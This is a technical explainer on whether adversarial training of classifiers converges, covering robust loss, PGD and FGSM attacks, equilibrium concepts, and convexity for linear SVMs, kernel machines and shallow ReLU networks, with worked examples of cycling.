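# Convergence of adversarial training in convex and non-convex learning problems

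## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change meant to cause a mistake. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Training chooses the function's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, so that it labels known examples correctly. A classifier that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a linear classifier that confused handwritten 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time, and its error rate rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range.

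In adversarial training, the trainer computes such changes against the current model, adjusts the model to do better on the changed inputs, and then repeats both steps with the adjusted model. Each adjustment to the model also changes the inputs it is trained on next, so it is not obvious that the process converges, or even what convergence should mean.

### The objective

An input $x$ is a list of numbers, $y$ is its correct label, and $w$ is the model's weights. The loss $\ell(w, x, y)$ measures how badly the model with weights $w$ does on $x$. Ordinary training adjusts $w$ to make the average loss over $n$ training examples small.

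Now add an attacker, who knows the model and may add a perturbation $\delta$ to each input. The only restriction is that the size of $\delta$ must not exceed a number $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. Size depends on the choice of norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change must stay within $\varepsilon$. The trainer's problem becomes

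$$\min_w L_{\text{rob}}(w), \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(w, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The robust loss, $L_{\text{rob}}$, is the average, over the data, of the highest loss the attacker can cause. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) defines it on the training set, as here. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) averages the same expression over the whole distribution the data come from. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues explain that the objective is attractive because a robust loss close to zero guarantees that no perturbation within the radius fools the model on that data, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

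### Finding the worst perturbation

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an explicit solution. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the model predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, the worst perturbation under the $\ell_\infty$ norm is $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score of the correct class. The input $x$ does not appear in the formula, so all inputs of one class receive the same shift.

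Deep networks have no such formula, and the trainer has to approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as if it were linear near $x$ and takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(w, x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-y w^\top x})$, this single step lands exactly on the worst perturbation. For a curved loss it may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

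$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w, x^{k}, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Although the method is called "descent", the attacker climbs the loss, which is equivalent to descending its negative. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and $\varepsilon = 8$, on pixel values between 0 and 255. They started each run from a random point inside the permitted region.

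On a deep network, both methods find a loss that the attacker can reach, but neither rules out a worse perturbation elsewhere in the region. A robustness figure is therefore always specific to the attack used to measure it.

### Two procedures with one name

The objective does not fix how to pursue it, and the literature uses "adversarial training" for at least two procedures. In best-response training the trainer refits the model completely after each attack:

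```
repeat:
    for each i:  δ_i ← the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises ℓ(w, x_i + δ, y_i)
    w ← the weights that minimise the average of ℓ(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i),
        with every δ_i held fixed
```

In gradient adversarial training the attack is the same, but the trainer takes only one step downhill before the next attack:

```
repeat:
    for each i:  δ_i ← the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises ℓ(w, x_i + δ, y_i)
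    w ← w − η · (average over i of ∇_w ℓ(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i)),
        with every δ_i held fixed
```

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With deep networks, the trainer usually approximates the maximum with PGD and averages over a small random batch of examples.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse best-response training with a penalty on large weights added to the loss. They regard the gradient steps used in practice as an approximation to the full refit. Charles and colleagues, and also Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, treat the single gradient step as an algorithm in its own right. Other procedures fall between these two, such as the five gradient steps per attack that Balcan and colleagues took in an experiment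 on handwritten digits. A theorem about one end of this range does not automatically hold at the other, so the meaning of "adversarial training does not converge" depends on which procedure the theorem covers.

In both procedures the attack is greedy, meaning that the attacker maximises the loss of the current model only and ignores both earlier models and how the trainer will respond. The trainer also ignores how the attacker will respond, since each update treats the perturbations as constants even though they will change as soon as the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in FGSM the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent through the attack gives the trainer no information about how the attacker will react.

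### Four meanings of convergence

A researcher in optimisation would first ask whether the robust loss after round $t$, $L_{\text{rob}}(w_t)$, approaches the lowest value it can take. Charles and colleagues prove that it does for gradient adversarial training of a linear model. This result describes only the loss, and many different weights can have the same loss.

Convergence can also mean that the weights settle, so that $w_t$ approaches some fixed $w$. Balcan and colleagues track this in experiments through the distance $\|w_{t+1} - w_t\|$ between successive rounds. If this distance does not tend to zero, the weights do not converge. They may still fail to converge if it does, because the sum of ever smaller steps can grow without bound, as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ does.

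In classification, weights often grow without limit during training. Take a single training example $x = 1$ with label $y = 1$, and the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$. The loss is about 0.31 at $w = 1$ and about 0.007 at $w = 5$, and no finite $w$ brings it to zero, so successful training pushes the weight towards infinity. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves the sign of $w^\top x$ unchanged, so the predictions depend only on the direction $w/\|w\|$, which can settle while the length grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient descent behaves this way whenever some linear classifier gets every training example right. The length grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the direction approaches the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example.

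With an attacker present, the radius $\varepsilon$ determines whether the weights can converge as the loss approaches its minimum. Li and colleagues compare $\varepsilon$ with the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, measured in the attacker's norm. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that margin, the robust loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but has no finite minimiser, so only the direction of the weights can converge. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the robust loss has exactly one finite minimiser, to which the weights themselves can converge.

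The direction of the weights can converge without the loss falling at every step. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study gradient adversarial training of logistic regression with any constant step size, on data that a linear classifier can still separate under attack. The direction always converges, but they construct datasets on which the robust loss increases from one step to the next infinitely often.

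The remaining meaning comes from game theory. Let $f(w, \delta)$ be the average loss of the model $w$ on data attacked with $\delta$; the trainer wants it low and the attacker wants it high. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*, \delta^*)$ from which neither side gains by moving alone:

$$f(w^*, \delta) \le f(w^*, \delta^*) \le f(w, \delta^*) \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } \delta.$$

This is a stronger requirement than minimising the robust loss, and it can be impossible to meet. Suppose the trainer picks a number $w$ between 0 and 1, the attacker picks a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $(w - \delta)^2$. The robust loss is the larger of $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$, and its minimum is $\tfrac14$, at $w = \tfrac12$. But the attacker's best choices against $w = \tfrac12$ are 0 and 1, and once the attacker has committed to either, the trainer can reduce the loss to zero by moving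 to the same number. So no pair is an equilibrium. In best-response training, the trainer picks 0, the attacker picks 1, the trainer moves to 1, the attacker moves to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The robust loss is 1 in every round, four times its minimum.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for adversarial training because it belongs to games in which both sides move at once. In adversarial training, the trainer commits to a model and the attacker then responds to it. The solution to such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that the minimiser of the robust loss is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the classifier as leader. In the toy game, this minimiser is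 $w = \tfrac12$. Another option is to let the players randomise. If the attacker tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1, the trainer's best reply is $\tfrac12$, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that, under mild-looking conditions, approximate equilibria exist in classification when both sides may randomise.

### Convergence is not robust accuracy

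Users of a classifier care about its robust accuracy on new data, which is the share of new inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. None of the four kinds of convergence guarantees by itself that this share will be high.

The lowest achievable robust loss may be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks converged to useless classifiers that predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. The robust loss on the training examples can also keep falling while robust accuracy on test data gets worse. This is called robust overfitting, and *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes it to networks memorising features that an attacker can exploit.

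Even when training converges to a direction, that direction may not be robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes settings in which ordinary training of a two-layer network converges toward solutions that small perturbations can fool, even though robust networks fit the same examples. That result concerns training without an attacker, but it shows that one has to establish what a procedure converges to as well as whether it converges. A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily robust either, so Balcan and colleagues need a separate proof that the equilibrium of their linear game is.

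### Convex losses and convex-concave games

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Its graph can be shaped like a bowl, but not like an egg box with many separate dips. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so moving downhill can't leave you stuck in a higher valley. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, like a dome.

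A loss is convex in the weights if it forms a bowl as $w$ varies, with the attacked inputs fixed. A game is convex-concave if the loss also forms a dome as $\delta$ varies, with the model fixed, so that its graph looks like a saddle. If the players' sets of choices are also convex, closed and bounded, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. Jin and colleagues note that variants of gradient descent and ascent find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently in convex-concave games, but that in other games the order of play matters and the updates can end in a cycle.

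A linear support vector machine (SVM) has the first property but not the second. Its hinge loss on an attacked input, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top(x + \delta))$, is convex in $w$ for a fixed attack. For a fixed model, the loss is flat at zero and then rises linearly as $\delta$ pushes the input towards the wrong side. It is therefore convex in $\delta$ too, whereas the theory of convex-concave games requires it to be concave in $\delta$. The toy loss $(w-\delta)^2$ is also convex in both variables.

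Alternating best responses may not converge even in a convex-concave game. Suppose the trainer chooses $w$ to minimize the loss $w\delta$ and the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize it, with both numbers between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is linear in each variable, so it is convex in $w$ and concave in $\delta$, and $(0, 0)$ is a Nash equilibrium. If the trainer starts at $w = 1$, the attacker chooses $\delta = 1$, the trainer switches to $w = -1$, the attacker switches to $\delta = -1$, and the trainer returns to $w = 1$. The cycle then repeats without reaching the equilibrium.

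This makes two well-known findings hard to reconcile. Balcan and colleagues prove that best-response training of a linear SVM can go on forever without the weights settling, even though the loss is convex in the weights. For deep networks, the loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the attacker's perturbation. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training data fell steadily as they trained such networks, and they reported accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

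## For which models is the robust training problem convex?

The robust loss is convex in the weights whenever the ordinary loss is convex in the weights for every fixed input. Take two weight vectors $w$ and $v$, a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and write $L_\delta$ for the average loss under the perturbations $\delta$. If each $L_\delta$ is convex, then

$$\max_\delta L_\delta(tw + (1-t)v) \;\le\; \max_\delta\big[t L_\delta(w) + (1-t)L_\delta(v)\big] \;\le\; t\max_\delta L_\delta(w) + (1-t)\max_\delta L_\delta(v).$$

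The left side is the robust loss at a point between $w$ and $v$, and the right side is the height at that point of the straight line joining the robust losses at $w$ and $v$, so the robust loss is convex. The argument does not depend on how the loss varies with $\delta$. It covers linear classifiers and kernel machines, but not neural networks with a hidden layer, because their loss is not convex in the weights even without an attacker.

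A convex robust loss can still be hard to minimise, because training requires computing the maximum over $\delta$. For linear models, this maximum has a formula.

### The robust loss of a linear model

The usual losses for linear classifiers have the form $f(-y\,w^\top x)$ with $f$ increasing: $f(z) = \max(0, 1+z)$ gives the hinge loss and $f(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ the logistic loss. The signed score $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation changes it to $y\,w^\top x + y\,w^\top\delta$, and since $f$ is increasing, the attacker only has to make $y\,w^\top\delta$ as negative as possible. The dual norm of $w$ measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move the score:

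$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w^\top u.$$

With radius $\varepsilon$ the attacker can lower the signed score by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, whichever the label, because the permitted region contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$. The highest loss on the example is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f\big(-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big) = f\big(-y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

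For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the case that Charles and colleagues treat, the dual norm is the Euclidean length $\|w\|_2$. The inner product $w^\top u$ is largest when $u$ points along $w$, so the worst perturbation is $-y\,\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, each coordinate contributes at most $|w_j|$, and the dual norm is their sum, $\|w\|_1$.

Take $w = (3, -4)$, $x = (1, 0.5)$ and $y = 1$, so that the signed score is $3 - 2 = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

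| Attack | Worst $\delta$ | Drop in score | New score | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| $\ell_2$ | $(-0.06, 0.08)$ | $0.1 \times 5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(-0.1, 0.1)$ | $0.1 \times 7$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the $\ell_2$ attacker only reaches the decision boundary, while the $\ell_\infty$ attacker pushes the score to $-0.4$ and changes the prediction.

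The worst shift for one class is the exact opposite of the worst shift for the other. So a single perturbation added to every input can change a linear SVM's predictions in at most one of its two predicted classes, as Su, Li and Cui (2022) prove in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*.

The formula also shows the convexity directly. The term $-y\,w^\top x$ is linear in $w$, and a norm is convex by the triangle inequality, so their sum is convex, and applying an increasing convex $f$ keeps it convex. The function has to be increasing because a decreasing one, such as $f(t)=-t$, can make the norm term concave.

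Substituting the formula into the training problem removes the attacker altogether. What remains is direct robust minimisation, which for the hinge loss and a classifier with an offset $b$ is

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives this version and notes that it is computationally tractable. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it can be written as a linear program. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) also trains linear classifiers by linear programming, using a related worst-case loss and without generating adversarial examples. General-purpose convex solvers can be slow on large datasets, so *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues,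 2024) develops specialised ones, based on projected gradient descent for classification and repeated ridge regression for regression.

After the substitution, the objective still has a kink wherever a weight equals zero, because $\|w\|_1$ is not differentiable there. As the weight crosses zero, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of that coordinate jumps between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$.

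### Convex in the perturbation too

For fixed $w$, the hinge and logistic losses are convex in $\delta$, and the example shows that the hinge loss is not concave. The hinge loss is 0.7 under the perturbation $(-0.1, 0.1)$. Under the opposite perturbation $(0.1, -0.1)$, the score rises to 1.7 and the loss is 0. The midpoint of these perturbations is $\delta = 0$, where the loss is also 0. If the loss were concave, it would be at least 0.35 there, the average of the losses at the two perturbations.

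So the game between trainer and attacker is not convex-concave, even though the robust loss is convex in $w$, and theorems about convex-concave games do not apply. An equilibrium may still exist, as in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, but this needs a separate proof. The robust loss is the objective of a minimisation problem in which a formula has replaced the attacker's maximisation, so its convexity guarantees nothing about a procedure in which the trainer and attacker take turns.

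### How the robust loss differs from regularisation

An ordinary SVM minimises the hinge loss plus a regularisation penalty on the size of $w$. The robust hinge loss also contains a norm of $w$, but inside the hinge. An example whose signed score exceeds $1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ therefore adds nothing to the robust loss, whereas a penalty outside the hinge applies however well the classifier does.

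Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the attacker to which the outside penalty corresponds. Theirs has a total budget $B$ to divide among all training points. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\| \le B}\; \sum_i \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; B\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\big).$$

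On such data every classifier gets at least one point wrong. That point is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so using the whole budget on it raises the loss by $\|w\|_*$ per unit. Spreading the budget over several points cannot raise the total loss more, because the slope of the hinge never exceeds 1. The worst-case loss is therefore the same if the attacker may move only one point, by up to $B$.

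The assumption that the data are not separable matters, because on separable data the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the attacked loss. For example, if every point has a signed score of 3, the attacked loss stays at zero under a small budget, while the penalty is still positive.

In adversarial training, each point can be perturbed by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Suppose that $w = (3,-4)$ gives three training points signed scores of 1, $-1$ and 3. Their hinge losses are 0, 2 and 0, for a total of 2. If the points share an $\ell_2$ perturbation budget of 0.1, the worst-case total is 2.5, which is the clean loss plus $0.1\,\|w\|_2$. If each point has its own budget of 0.1, the total rises to 3, because the first two losses increase by 0.5 each and the third stays at 0. A penalty of $0.3\,\|w\|_2$, which covers all three budgets, would give 3.5. Adversarial training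 of an SVM thus resembles regularisation whose strength depends on how many points are close to the boundary or beyond it.

Xu and colleagues consider independent perturbations too pessimistic because they let every point be at its worst at once. This objection is fair if the perturbations represent noise in the training data. But the independent model is appropriate for an attacker who alters each new input at test time, because that attacker has no budget shared across inputs.

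### Kernel machines: convex, but without the formula

A kernel machine predicts with $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$. The model is a linear function of a transformed input $\phi(x)$, which may have infinitely many coordinates. At any fixed input the prediction is linear in $f$, so with a convex loss the robust loss is still convex in $f$. But the prediction is not linear in $x$, so the formula for the worst perturbation of a linear model no longer applies. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren et al., 2025) describes the attacker's problem as non-concave and generally intractable.

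Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call adversarial training of these models a non-convex problem that remains open. The exact robust loss is still convex in $f$, and the non-convexity comes from the attacker's search and from the approximations people use. The solution may also be hard to represent. Without an attacker, the best $f$ is a combination of $n$ kernel functions, one per training point. An attacker makes the loss depend on $f$ at infinitely many nearby inputs, and Yadav and colleagues note that nothing then guarantees a finite solution of this form.

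One remedy is to let the attacker perturb $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$. The model is linear in $\phi(x)$, so the formula returns, with hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon'\|f\|)$. To be safe against input perturbations of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$, the radius $\varepsilon'$ must be large enough to cover them. For the Gaussian kernel this requires

$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma\varepsilon^2}},$$

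which is about 0.67 for $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, train on this objective and call it equivalent to the original problem. The theorem they rely on, from Xu and colleagues, is an inequality: the ball around $\phi(x)$ contains many vectors that no actual input produces. What they minimise is an upper bound, which Yadav and colleagues consider often over-conservative.

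The bound is at least practical to compute. Wu and colleagues report that computing the kernel takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates, and they reduce this to order $td$ for $t$ iterations by sampling one training example and one random feature at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues use the squared loss, for which the worst case is $(|y - f(x)| + \varepsilon'\|f\|)^2$. They solve a short series of kernel ridge regressions, each taking on the order of $n^3$ operations.

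Yadav and colleagues keep the attack in input space and approximate it instead. For small $\varepsilon$ the prediction changes by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$, and multiplying this by the steepest slope $C$ of the loss gives the objective

$$\min_f\; \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(f(x_i)) + C\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

This is convex in $f$ for two-class problems. Its solution needs $d+1$ coefficients per training point instead of one, so 60,000 images of 784 pixels require 47 million coefficients. The approximation also moves the perturbation outside the loss, into a term that is linear in $\delta$, which makes this a true convex-concave problem. Alternating gradient steps on $f$ and $\delta$ are then guaranteed to converge, provided that $\lambda$ is positive. The resulting classifiers were more robust than ordinary kernel logistic regression, but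 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed inputs of all the models compared.

### Shallow ReLU networks as convex programs

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes $\sum_j \alpha_j \max(0, u_j^\top x)$. Its loss is not convex in the weights $u_j$ and $\alpha_j$, but in 2020 Pilanci and Ergen found a convex problem with the same minimum. Each hidden unit is active on some training inputs and inactive on the rest, and there are only finitely many such activation patterns. Once a unit's pattern is fixed, its output on the training data is linear in its weights. The convex problem therefore has separate weight vectors for each possible pattern, with linear constraints that force each vector to produce its assigned pattern. For a convex loss with the usual penalty on squared weights, the two problems have the same minimum if the network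 is wide enough, and $n+1$ hidden units are always enough for $n$ training inputs.

An attacker complicates this, because moving an input can switch a unit on or off. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, add constraints that forbid any switching within the perturbation radius. Near each training input $x_k$ the network then acts as a linear function with some weight vector $a_k$, and under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the robust hinge loss takes the familiar form

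$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\,a_k^\top x_k + \varepsilon\|a_k\|_1\big).$$

The constraints exclude networks that are robust even though some of their units switch on or off. So the program gives an upper bound on the original network's lowest robust loss, whereas the version without an attacker is exact.

The number of patterns is the main computational burden. It is at most $2r\,(e(n-1)/r)^r$, where $r$ is the rank of the data, usually the number of input coordinates. For 40 points in the plane the bound is 11,239, and for 1,000 points of rank 10 it is about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Attacks can only add patterns. Bai and colleagues therefore sample a subset of the patterns. They show that for ordinary training, a sample size proportional to $n$ is enough that one more random pattern is unlikely to help. With the squared loss, each iteration of their solver then takes on the order of $n^2d^2$ operations.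 *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) also reports good performance from small samples of patterns.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, avoid sampling by starting from a trained network. They fix its activation patterns and output weights and solve for the remaining weights with a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints. They minimize the squared error plus a penalty on an upper bound for the network's Lipschitz constant, rather than the robust loss. The Lipschitz constant is the most the network's output can change per unit of $\ell_2$ change in the input. The solution is never worse than the starting network on this objective, but it is optimal only among networks with the same activation patterns and output weights.

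On five small regression datasets, with 100 hidden units, the method lowered the objective by 4% to 7% on average compared with an existing non-convex solver. With only a random 50 of the 100 patterns, the objective was higher than the solver's on all five datasets, and on two of them it roughly doubled. With 50 patterns and the ordinary weight penalty in place of the Lipschitz one, the convex program did better than stochastic gradient descent on two datasets and worse on three.

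## Why can a support vector machine retrained on its own worst cases cycle forever?

Suppose the data have a single feature that equals the label, so $x = y$, and the attacker may move it by up to $\varepsilon = 2$. The trainer minimises the hinge loss plus a small penalty on the weight:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w(x+\delta)\big) + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\,w^2.$$

The loss depends on the attacked input only through the signed feature $s = y(x+\delta)$, which is 1 before any attack. If $w$ is positive, the attacker lowers $s$ to $-1$. The hinge loss is then $\max(0, 1+w)$, and the best refit is $w = -1$, the weight of smallest magnitude that brings this loss to zero. If $w$ is negative, the attacker raises $s$ to 3, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-3w)$, and the best refit is $w = \tfrac13$. Because this weight is positive, the next attack sets $s$ to $-1$ again, and $w$ alternates between $-1$ and $\tfrac13$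 forever.

| Weight under attack | Signed feature after attack | Hinge loss under attack | Refitted weight | Hinge loss after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/3$ | $-1$ | $4/3$ | $-1$ | 0 |
| $-1$ | $3$ | $4$ | $1/3$ | 0 |

Each refit brings the loss on the current attacked data to zero, and the next attack raises it, alternately to 4 and $\tfrac43$. These are the values of the robust hinge loss, $1 - w + 2|w|$, at the two weights in the cycle. The minimum of this loss is 1, at $w = 0$, so both weights do worse under attack than a classifier that ignores the input.

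A heavier penalty does not stop the cycle. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and $\lambda \ge 9$, the refitted weights still alternate between $-1/\lambda$ and $3/\lambda$, though both shrink toward zero as $\lambda$ grows.

### Why convexity does not stop the cycle

In this example the robust hinge loss is the larger of two convex functions, $\max(0, 1+w)$ and $\max(0, 1-3w)$. Their graphs cross at $w = 0$, where the robust loss is smallest. Best-response training minimises one function at a time, each time reaching a point where the other is high. Convexity guarantees that the trainer can solve each refit, but each refit is a different problem from minimising the robust loss.

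*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general condition under which this kind of retraining converges. In its setting, each model is fitted to optimality on data that respond to the previous model. Suppose the loss curves upwards in the weights at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the weights or the data change, and the data move by at most $\kappa$ per unit of change in the weights. If $\kappa < \gamma/\beta$, each refit multiplies the distance to a unique stable model by at most $\kappa\beta/\gamma$.

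An SVM with a penalty has the required curvature, with $\gamma = \lambda$. But the gradient of the hinge loss jumps at its kink, so no finite $\beta$ exists. No finite $\kappa$ exists either, because the greedy attack on a feature changes by $2\varepsilon$ when that feature's weight crosses zero, however small the change in the weight.

Either kind of jump can cause a cycle on its own. In one example from *Performative Prediction*, the loss is hinge-like and the data change smoothly with the model, but retraining alternates between two points even when the data's response is arbitrarily weak. The toy game with the loss $(w-\delta)^2$ has a smooth loss, but it cycles because the attacker's best choice jumps when $w$ crosses $\tfrac12$.

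### Why the weights change sign

Balcan and colleagues extend the analysis to linear classifiers with many features under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their trainer minimises the expected hinge loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error. They assume that feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and that the features are independent given the label, but they otherwise allow any distribution.

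They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, which means that the attacker can cancel its mean or reverse it. Their sign-flip theorem concerns the weight $w_i^{(t)}$ on such a feature after round $t$:

$$w_i^{(t)} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{(t+1)} \le 0, \qquad\quad w_i^{(t)} < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{(t+1)} \ge 0.$$

Suppose a feature has a positive weight. The attacker shifts the signed feature down by $\varepsilon$, so its new mean $\mu_i - \varepsilon$ is zero or negative. If the refitted model still gave this feature a positive weight, the feature's average contribution to the signed score would be zero or negative. Since the hinge loss is convex and the features are independent, replacing the contribution with its average cannot raise the expected loss. Removing that average cannot raise it either. Setting the weight to zero therefore does not raise the expected hinge loss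 and strictly reduces the penalty, so the positive weight was not optimal.

When a weight changes sign, it moves by at least its own size. The whole weight vector therefore satisfies

$$\big\|w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\big\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i \text{ non-robust}} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

This does not rule out convergence, because the weights on the non-robust features could shrink to zero. To prove that the procedure does not converge, one has to show that the trainer keeps using those features.

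### When the trainer keeps using non-robust features

For this step, Balcan and colleagues adapt a data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The first feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are only weakly related to the label. Tsipras and colleagues make them Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

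A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all $d$ has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ moves the mean to $-\eta y$, and the accuracy falls below 1%.

Balcan and colleagues let each weak feature have any distribution with a positive mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, where $\sigma \ge 1$. They assume $\varepsilon > 2\mu_j$ for every weak feature. The greedy attack then changes the mean from $\mu_j$ to $\mu_j - \varepsilon$, which is negative and larger in absolute value. The attacked feature is therefore at least as useful to the trainer as the clean one, if its weight has the opposite sign.

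Write $\mu'$ for the list of weak means. The theorem applies if

$$p \;<\; 1 - \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu'\|_2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu'\|_2^2}\right) - \frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}},$$

and it guarantees that in every round the weak features carry a minimum share of the squared weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \ge 2} w_j^2}{\|w\|_2^2} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \sum_{j\ge 2}(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

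The proof compares two ways of fitting the attacked data. A model that relies mainly on the first feature has an average hinge loss of at least 1 on the examples where that feature is wrong, so its overall hinge loss is at least $1-p$. A weight vector of the same length, with weights proportional to the attacked means, averages out the noise in the weak features. Its hinge loss is at most the sum of the terms subtracted from 1 in the condition. When that sum is below $1-p$, the model that relies mainly on the first feature cannot be the best fit.

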